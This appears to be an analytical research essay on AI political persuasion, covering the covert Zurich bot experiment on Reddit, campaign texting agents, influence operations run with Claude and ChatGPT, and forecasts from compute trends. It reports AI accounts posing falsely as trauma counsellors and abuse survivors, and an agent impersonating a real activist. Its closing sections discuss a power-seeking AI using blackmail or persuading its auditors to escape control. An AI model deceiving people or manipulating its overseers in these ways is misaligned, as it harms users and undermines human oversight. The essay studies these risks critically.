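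| Returning to the same person | Eight weeks of occasional arguments from a chatbot had almost no effect |
| Playing a role, such as a therapist | Covert accounts did this on Reddit, but nobody isolated its effect |
| Faking a crowd of supporters | Common in influence operations, mostly with little reach |

They also gave reasons why AI might be less persuasive than people. It has no body or first-hand experience, people may distrust it, and a private chat with a machine may lack the pressure to conform to a group. Fake accounts are partly a way to recreate that pressure, because a hundred of them can look like public opinion.

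### Covert accounts on Change My View

The closest thing to a field test of persuasive agents took place on Reddit's Change My View forum, where posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with the forum's users without telling them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive that moderators later released, which contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts.

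A typical personalized reply went through four steps:

1. A language model read the poster's earlier posts and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B supplied candidate replies, 16 in all.
3. Another model compared the candidates in a tournament.
4. The account posted the winner after a random delay.

Some replies used no personal data, and others came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on comments with deltas. The team also instructed the models not to prioritize ethical considerations.

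The Zurich team claimed in a draft paper, since taken down, that its accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. All three experimental conditions used AI, so the human baseline came from other people who replied on the forum. Those people chose which threads to answer, and some probably put in little effort, while each AI account posted the best of 16 drafts. The comparison also relies on deltas, which are yes-or-no marks that posters award in public and can't be converted into percentage points on an agreement scale.

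The people who post on this forum have asked for counterarguments, so they may be unusually persuadable. Forum members also pointed out that some of them may have been bots. Outsiders can't easily check either possibility, because the archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment.

The accounts also lied about who they were, which makes the result even harder to interpret. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a first-person identity, such as lawyer, trauma counsellor, abuse survivor or immigrant. These claims were false, since the accounts were bots. A poster who gave a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may have been responding to the invented career more than to the argument.

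About 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the poster, though 73% also conceded something. Three-quarters appealed to an outside source such as a law or a study, whereas most human counterarguments in earlier research on the same forum made no claim to authority. That comparison is suggestive, but the human comments came from other threads, and a Llama model did the labelling. Jaidka and Ahmed also didn't test which tactics earned deltas.

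The experiment had finished before anyone objected, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's timeline, although they call it discontinued. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Users were angry that nobody had asked for their consent and that bots had profiled them and posed as victims of trauma. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

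### AI on the phone

Speech may remove one weakness on Burtell and Woodside's list, the lack of a human voice. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment published in *PNAS* by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues. They recruited about 4,300 American adults through a survey company in May and June 2025 and asked for their views on government spending. AI agents then talked to them by phone about either national defence or aid to the poor, using a randomly assigned male or female voice.

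The voice made no meaningful difference on average. Women were more open to changing their minds than men, and people changed their views more on defence than on aid. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary, adds that female voices did worse when arguing for positions that clash with gender stereotypes.

The experiment shows that software can hold thousands of live political phone calls. But the participants had signed up for a study, so it doesn't measure how many voters would stay on the line with an uninvited AI caller. The researchers varied the voice and the topic, so the results don't show whether a call persuades better than a typed chat. OpenAI's earlier test gives some reason to doubt that it does, since GPT-4o was less persuasive than a person in spoken conversation.

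It is also unclear whether an agent gains much by talking for longer. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research in which extended conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. The British experiments did find an advantage for conversation, but only a very small one for personal data. Longer conversations and personal data are the main advantages a more patient, better-informed agent would have with a stranger, so I expect agents to make each such conversation only modestly more persuasive.

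### Texting voters before the midterms

Campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters before the US midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes agents that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of conversations a day. The agents record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

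These systems were less independent than the word "agent" suggests, because they mostly didn't choose whom to contact. According to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human writes and sends the first message in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter replies.

The best public figures on reach come from Vector Political, a firm that sells this service. By July it had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. The firm also told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, which would mean at least 125,000 replies if each text had gone to a different person. The difference may be because people received several texts each, or because many replies were too short to count as conversations. Tadepalli notes that another campaign had a response rate of only 1.7%.

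Of the people who respond to Vector Political, 10% to 20% exchange ten or more texts. By the firm's own figures, this means 0.5% to 2% of the people it contacts have a long conversation. That is far more people than a small campaign could talk to with volunteers, which gives some support to the claim that agents raise the number of conversations. None of these figures measures whether anyone changed their mind or their vote.

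Each text conversation is probably also less persuasive than the ones in experiments. Convos, another firm in this market, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to match human speed and length. Texting bots reply quickly, but short messages leave little room for the many facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive.

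Automated testing is more likely to help a campaign get replies than to help it change opinions. If an agent tries two ways of arguing and one moves people by 1 point more than the other, detecting the difference takes about 14,000 people per version, by the same calculation as for developers' release tests. The campaign would have to survey them all. Vector Political's conversations for the first half of the year would barely be enough for one such test. Detecting a rise in the response rate from 1.7% to 2.2% takes about 12,000 first messages per version, and the campaign can count replies without a survey. That rise would produce 29% more conversations, although the people it adds may be less interested than those who would have replied anyway.

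### Influence operations and their reach

Covert operations give a better view of what people do with agents when they ignore the rules. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes nine operations that used Claude. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. Five of the nine show the range:

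| Operation | What Claude helped to produce or run | Breakout category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets that looked spontaneous | One |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, with over 250 accounts commenting on their stories | Two |
| Election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and voter targeting by constituency | Two |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Batches of invented stories for automated videos | Three |
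| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, briefings and posts for an FM station | Four |

The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the ones Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. The radio operation reached the most people because the station already had listeners. Across the nine operations, the widest authentic reach came through state media, so an established audience seems to have mattered more than the number of accounts or articles.

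OpenAI has reported similar findings. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks, probably from China, that posted about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the first network's own activity and rated the second Category One. Tadepalli adds that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind scored above Category Two, and that many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. OpenAI's earlier 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, notes that such groups typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

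These reports probably understate what such operations can achieve, because they cover only the ones that the companies caught, sometimes before they had built an audience. OpenAI also notes that a Chinese strategy for such operations emphasizes open models that the operators run themselves, which OpenAI can't monitor. The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, not how many people it persuades.

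An operation can also succeed without persuading anyone. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, describe Russian campaigns that mainly try to change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches. An agreement scale would not measure this change in what people discuss, and a large volume of cheap content might help produce it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion.

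People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group, ran the operation that came closest to an independent agent, and it was also one of the most personal. They used a shared agent with its own long-term memory files. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by age, city, politics and arrest history.

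This is the most plausible way for an agent to have a much larger effect per conversation, because the contacts presumably trusted the activist, whereas participants in most experiments talked to a stranger. Nobody measured whether the contacts' opinions changed. The operation was also small, involving detailed profiles of dozens of people and one fabricated headline sent to just over 30 contacts at once. A false message about politics can put someone in Iran at risk of arrest, which may have been a greater danger to these contacts than a change in their opinions.

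Claude wrote content and made decisions about timing for an older influence-for-hire network, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*. More than 100 personas engaged with thousands of real accounts. This is good evidence that AI can multiply contacts, but it doesn't show how many real people cared.

### Platforms, identity checks and fatigue

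Platforms can limit the number of conversations by removing fake accounts, as X did with a network of 200,000 that Jackson and Hendrix mention, but operators adapt. The Malaysian platform warmed up its accounts so they looked real before use, and regularly changed their internet addresses. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Iranian users got around a block on Claude with foreign phone numbers, which suggests that checking a phone number makes an account harder to get but doesn't prove who is behind it.

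Stricter identity checks would make large networks more expensive, but they wouldn't stop a real person from lending an account to an agent. Burtell and Woodside also considered hidden signatures in AI text and rules requiring AI systems to identify themselves. They warned that people might still be persuaded by something they knew was a machine, and later experiments with labels support this warning. Identification may still reduce the number of conversations if people decline to start one with a bot. NPR reports that North Dakota and California already require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message.

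The law limits phone calls more directly. A 2024 decision by the Federal Communications Commission bars political calls with AI voices to American cellphones without the owner's consent. The conservative group Club for Growth asked for an exemption in August 2026, but a spokesperson said the commission had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). Without an exemption, a campaign would struggle to phone millions of strangers with AI voices.

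User fatigue may be a stronger limit than any of these. One voter in Cleveland told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed". Her annoyance fits the penalty for attempted persuasion reported in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. Agents make it easy for every campaign to send more messages, but they don't give voters more time to answer. If every campaign sends ten times as many texts and voters still answer one a week, the number of conversations stays the same and the response rate falls by 90%.

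### Personal agents

Personal agents avoid much of this problem because the user has chosen to use them. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that month that the agents can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA.

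Burtell and Woodside imagined how a companion chatbot might use such a position. When a user asks what to have for dinner, it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. After a televised debate, it asks what the user thought and then casts doubt on one of the candidates. No campaign would have to buy the user's attention, and the chatbot could choose when to bring up the subject.

The number of Muse users doesn't measure influence. The closest evidence on how an everyday assistant can affect political views is Kalla's eight-week experiment, which found a tiny effect. Its chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up. If that wait explains most of the result, an agent that can start the conversation might have a considerably larger effect. Users would also notice it more easily, and those who felt lobbied could turn it off.

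Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts building relationships and capturing attention as separate persuasive abilities. Short experiments with recruited strangers test neither, but a personal agent may have months to do both. Agents could therefore plausibly raise the effect per conversation by more than the evidence on strangers suggests.

An agent may not need to change a user's mind to influence a purchase. If it compares the products and the user only approves the order, the agent's choice largely determines what the user buys. A company could measure this influence by randomly varying which of two equally good products its agent recommends, much as the trial with data analysts used a coin toss to set an AI's recommendation.

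Sellers might also try to persuade the agent instead of its owner. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) found that agents exposed to an unrelated persuasive argument visited 16% more web domains in later research tasks than agents in a baseline condition. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and visiting more websites is very different from buying another product.

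## Forecasting harm from the measured curves

Forecasting harm from the measured curves requires an effect that grows smoothly with scale, a slope that stays about the same when the method changes, and a known link between the effect and the harm. The experiments on model size support smooth growth with diminishing returns. Even with diminishing returns, persuasiveness can keep growing steadily as long as developers keep multiplying their training compute.

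### Steady growth over time

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold each year. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g per year, then after t years

C = C₀ × gᵗ.

Putting this into the log-linear formula E = a + b log₁₀(C) gives

E = a + b log₁₀(C₀) + b × log₁₀(g) × t.

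Everything except t is now a constant, so the persuasive effect rises in a straight line over time. With the pooled slope of b = 1.59 percentage points (pp) and g = 5, it rises by 1.59 × 0.70 = 1.1pp a year.

Persuasiveness has diminishing returns to training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Starting from there, the first year's gain of 1.1 points takes 2 × 10²⁷ extra operations, and the second year's gain takes another 10²⁸.

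The forecast is more sensitive to uncertainty in the slope of persuasiveness against compute than to uncertainty in compute growth. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth, four to six times a year, gives a yearly gain in persuasiveness of 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points, while the slope's 95% interval gives 0.7 to 1.5 points. The slope among models that developers had post-trained themselves gives only 0.2 points a year, with an interval that includes a decline.

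Compute growth may also slow. Part of it comes from training runs, whose length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027 and to stop making economic sense beyond that length. If developers then stopped lengthening runs and changed nothing else, compute would grow by a factor of 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6 a year, and the persuasive effect would grow by 0.9pp a year. Developers could avoid this slowdown by training on more chips.

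The line must eventually flatten, because agreement can't pass 100. If average agreement starts at 50, the largest possible effect is 50 points. An effect of 13 points that grew by 1.1 points a year would take more than 30 years to reach that maximum, so it doesn't usefully limit a five-year forecast. The line could flatten much earlier if some people never change their minds. If half of all people never did, the largest possible average effect would be 25 points.

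*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with debaters and canvassers, gives some idea of how much more persuasive AI could become. Among people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% supported it after one conversation, while about half still did not. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 percentage points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement but 3.7 points at the 75th. This may be partly because people who already agree are closer to the top of the agreement scale, which would already limit the effect on some listeners.

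### The 2025 curve and the 2026 results

In the 2025 conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues used their fitted curve to forecast that models with 10 times the compute of the frontier at the time would be 1.59 percentage points more persuasive, and models with 100 times the compute 3.19 points more persuasive. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach the tenfold mark around October 2026 and the hundredfold mark in the spring of 2028.

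The expert study offers a rough test of the curve. In the spring of 2025, four commercial models with the information prompt had an average persuasive effect of 13.3pp. The AI persuaders in the expert study used the same strategy roughly nine months later, in conversations held in 2025 and 2026. The curve predicts a gain of 0.8pp over that time, to 14.1pp. The measured effect was between 12.9 and 13.9pp, depending on which experiments one pools.

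A forecast of no growth at all would have done just as well. The predicted gain is so small that several differences between the studies could hide or imitate it:

- **Controls.** The 2025 study mostly used a plain control group, while the expert study used an active control. A neutral chat with a machine might itself shift answers by a point.
- **Issues.** The debaters chose the ten issues in the expert study, picking ones they expected to argue well.
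- **Models.** The 2026 average includes the older GPT-4o, and the developers of the newer models have not disclosed their sizes, so we can't place them on the curve.
- **Prompts.** The information prompt doesn't help every model. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points on their support measure, and made no clear difference across four models together.

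The test can still rule out a large break. If persuasiveness had doubled between the two studies, the AI would have reached about 27pp, and none of these differences seems large enough to hide an increase of that size.

Human advocates on video provide a steadier benchmark. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Claude 3.5 and a video each raised support for a policy on immigrant students by about 13 points. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in August 2025 with four newer models. The video raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

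This gain of about 7 points is in the share of supporters, which moves more than average agreement. In Kalla's field experiment, a shift of 21 points in support corresponded to about 11 points on a 0 to 100 scale. At that rate, the newer chatbots gained 3 or 4 points on that scale, more than the compute line predicts for the year or so between the models. The conversion is crude, but the result would make sense if better post-training added to the gains from compute.

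Chen and colleagues' results also fit the weak link between compute and persuasion among commercial models. Grok 4 was at or near the bottom of their rankings, although its training run is the largest known to Epoch AI. Other developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

A change of format can mislead a forecaster even when the original curve is right. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12pp for written messages, but warned that training for persuasion might raise it. Later messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 reached only roughly 6 to 7pp, though these were on British issues. But in conversation, GPT-4.5 reached 15.5pp when given the information prompt. A forecaster who had taken 12pp as the limit for language models in general would have been wrong within about a year.

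The slope therefore doesn't meet the second condition, at least as a forecast for commercial products. It describes what happens when developers add compute and keep everything else the same, which they rarely do. The gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o is about what the slope predicts from three years of compute growth, but it appeared in less than eight months.

### From one conversation to public opinion

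Even a perfect forecast of the effect per conversation would not tell us how far public opinion will move. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that most research measures how persuasive a message is per person and neglects how many people see it. A simple formula combines the two and adds how much of the effect lasts:

average shift = share of people engaged × effect per conversation × share retained.

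Suppose a campaign gets 2% of the population to talk to its chatbot. This figure is an assumption, slightly above the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied to one campaign's AI texts. If each conversation is as persuasive as those in the expert study, the average shift right afterwards is

0.02 × 12.9 × 1 = 0.26pp.

Five to ten months later, only 1.9pp of the effect in the expert study remained. If the average shift fades in the same proportion, it falls to 0.04pp. The table shows how different changes would affect these results. The last two rows use invented values to show the effect of a large change in engagement or retention.

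| Change | Factor it acts on | Shift right afterwards (pp) | Shift 5–10 months later (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Ten times the training compute | Effect per conversation | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| New post-training that adds 3.5pp | Effect per conversation | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| An assistant that starts political conversations and engages 20% of people | Share engaged | 2.58 | 0.38 |
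| Repeated conversations that preserve the whole effect | Share retained | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Increasing compute tenfold raises the effect per conversation by about an eighth, while increasing engagement tenfold raises the total effect tenfold. Doubling the average shift through compute alone would take about eight tenfold increases, or more than 11 years at the current pace. A campaign could achieve the same doubling by engaging another 2% of the population.

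This comparison somewhat overstates how much engagement matters. The people who are hardest to reach are probably also less interested, so the effect per conversation may fall as a campaign expands. The factors may also affect one another, since a better model might hold people's attention for longer or make them come back. Nobody has measured how engagement or retention grows with scale, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. If two rival campaigns reach the same number of people with equally persuasive chatbots, their effects roughly cancel out, no matter how persuasive the chatbots are.

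An abrupt change could come fastest from the owner of a popular assistant, because people already talk to it. In a single update, the owner could switch the assistant from informing people, which had no detectable effect in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, to arguing for one side. The effect per conversation would then rise from about zero to several points for everyone who discusses the subject with it, even if the model were no better at persuading than before.

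Even a small, smoothly growing shift can reverse a close election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that a chatbot moved likely Trump voters towards Harris in about six minutes. Suppose that 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 10,000 votes. If a chatbot for the losing side has engaged 2% of voters, or 100,000 people, it can reverse the result by getting just over 5,000 of the winner's supporters among them to switch. We can't forecast which elections will be reversed without knowing the margins, but we can estimate how many. If margins are spread evenly between a 10-point loss and a 10-point win, improving a campaign's margin by half a point reverses 0.5 / 20 = 2.5% of elections, and improving it by a full point reverses 5%. So although each reversal is abrupt, the share of elections reversed grows smoothly with the shift in margin.

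### Sam Altman's forecast

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have very strange consequences. Tadepalli quotes the post as a sign of how seriously industry leaders take the risk.

The first part has come true in a limited sense. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reads the expert study as definitive evidence that AI can out-persuade people. That is a fair reading for typed conversations with strangers, where the AI beat world champions who had prepared for hours. But its lead disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, so its advantage seems to come from delivering more information rather than from special insight into people's minds.

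Altman also seems to have been right about the order. If the two British studies are comparable, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was already about as persuasive as the debaters. Chen and colleagues cite figures showing that the best models solved 1% of the problems in a test of research-level mathematics in June 2024 and 41% in December 2025. Mathematical ability rose much faster than persuasion, which reached expert level early and then grew slowly. Whether expert-level persuasion came "well before" general superhuman intelligence depends on when that intelligence arrives and how one defines it.

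Evidence for the strange consequences is weaker. Tadepalli found no sign of them in the 2026 midterms or in foreign influence operations. He searched political messages and social media, so he would have missed effects on companion chatbot users or changes in how a platform recommends content. Altman gave no date or measure for the consequences, so he isn't refuted if none were visible by late 2026. But people who expected expert-level persuasion to disrupt elections soon after it appeared have so far been wrong.

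### Three views of future harm

One view is that harm from persuasion will be gradual and forecastable. The effect has grown smoothly across four orders of magnitude of compute, and its trend line rises by only about a point a year. Models passed professional canvassers and champion debaters without any visible jump in their average effect. Other known ways to make a model more persuasive, such as choosing among more drafts, also seem to have diminishing returns. Society also has time to respond. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the LessWrong forum, recounts an argument that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits and push back. Warning people that a chatbot may be biased can already reduce its persuasive effect by more than a year of compute growth adds, although labelling its messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to reduce it.

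This view is convincing as long as methods and exposure stay roughly the same. It is less convincing for products, because a developer can quickly change a model's post-training or instructions. The forecaster would have to remeasure the effect after every major release, and would learn about a jump only after it had happened.

Others accept the curve but think it measures the wrong quantity. Mass opinion depends on attention, and how much attention a message gets varies far more than how persuasive it is. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news even when AI use is widespread. They think AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform how people understand politics. The best direct evidence for this view is Kalla's eight-week field experiment, which found a tiny effect.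 The strategies that changed opinions most were also not the best for getting signatures, which is another reason to doubt that a curve of average agreement tracks what matters.

This fits the political evidence better than a forecast from compute does, but it doesn't imply that harm will stay small. The *Framework* paper concludes that chatbots probably pose no substantial threat to democracies today because campaigns struggle to get people to use them, and that the risk will probably grow as more people use chatbots. If so, forecasters should track how many people discuss politics, health or money with an assistant, how often they do, and whether the assistant takes a side, though companies hold most of this data.

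The third view is that an abrupt change remains likely. The best argument for it is that the experiments test a narrow kind of persuasion on strangers, while a very capable AI could choose its targets and methods. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could back several human proxies and need only be about as good as the most powerful figures in history. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong post, argues that bribery and blackmail work better than argument. An AI that learned everyone's secrets, fears and desires could use them without convincing anyone that its aims were good.

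An AI could also shape the evidence that people use to judge its arguments. It could do this without lying, by highlighting some facts and ignoring others, according to the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. Burtell and Woodside expected AI systems to gain influence through ongoing relationships with users, which short experiments with strangers can't test. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies that build persuasive models could decide which positions the models argue for. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that many people, perhaps including himself, would succumb to super-persuasive superintelligences.

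These arguments show that a smooth curve cannot rule out an abrupt change, but not that a large one is likely. Some people in history talked their way to power, but many others tried and failed, and luck and institutions helped decide who succeeded. Blackmail depends on finding secrets and making credible threats, so an AI's ability to blackmail would grow with its hacking and planning abilities more than with its skill in debate. Small abrupt changes have already happened, in post-training and in models' willingness to argue for harmful causes. We have plausible mechanisms for a large abrupt change, but no measured trend from which to calculate its probability.

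### What carries over to other AI harms

Tadepalli sees persuasion as a rare chance to check how well AI progress carries over from tasks with clear answers to fuzzier ones. He suggests the gap between laboratory results and real politics may help us judge whether it will extend to other fuzzy work, such as AI research.

Persuasion is a useful comparison for AI research and hacking, but the size of its gap between laboratory and real-world performance probably doesn't transfer to them. Campaign chatbots fail mostly because voters ignore them. A company that uses AI for research wants the results, and an AI can hack people who never agreed to talk to it. AI may also do worse at these tasks outside the laboratory, but for other reasons.

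Breaking harm into factors transfers better. For fraud, the total loss is roughly the number of people contacted, times the share who fall for it, times the average loss per victim. If the share rises slowly with model size while agents multiply the number of contacts, the total loss can jump even though the measured ability rises smoothly. For any harm of this kind, researchers should measure each factor and check which is changing fastest.

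Persuasion is a poor guide to harms that need only one success. It is measured as an average effect over thousands of people, which smooths out surprising individual responses and sudden gains on particular issues. An attacker trying to break into a power grid needs only one attempt to work, and may suddenly succeed after learning the last step of a long procedure. For tasks like that, the smooth persuasion curve doesn't settle the dispute over emergent abilities.

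The measured curves are also weak evidence about AI systems that try to escape human control, even by persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful aims might persuade the people responsible for auditing it. It would need to convince only a few people. It might know them well, and they might rely on it for information about its own behaviour. We can infer little about whether they would give in from an average shift among British strangers discussing public policy.
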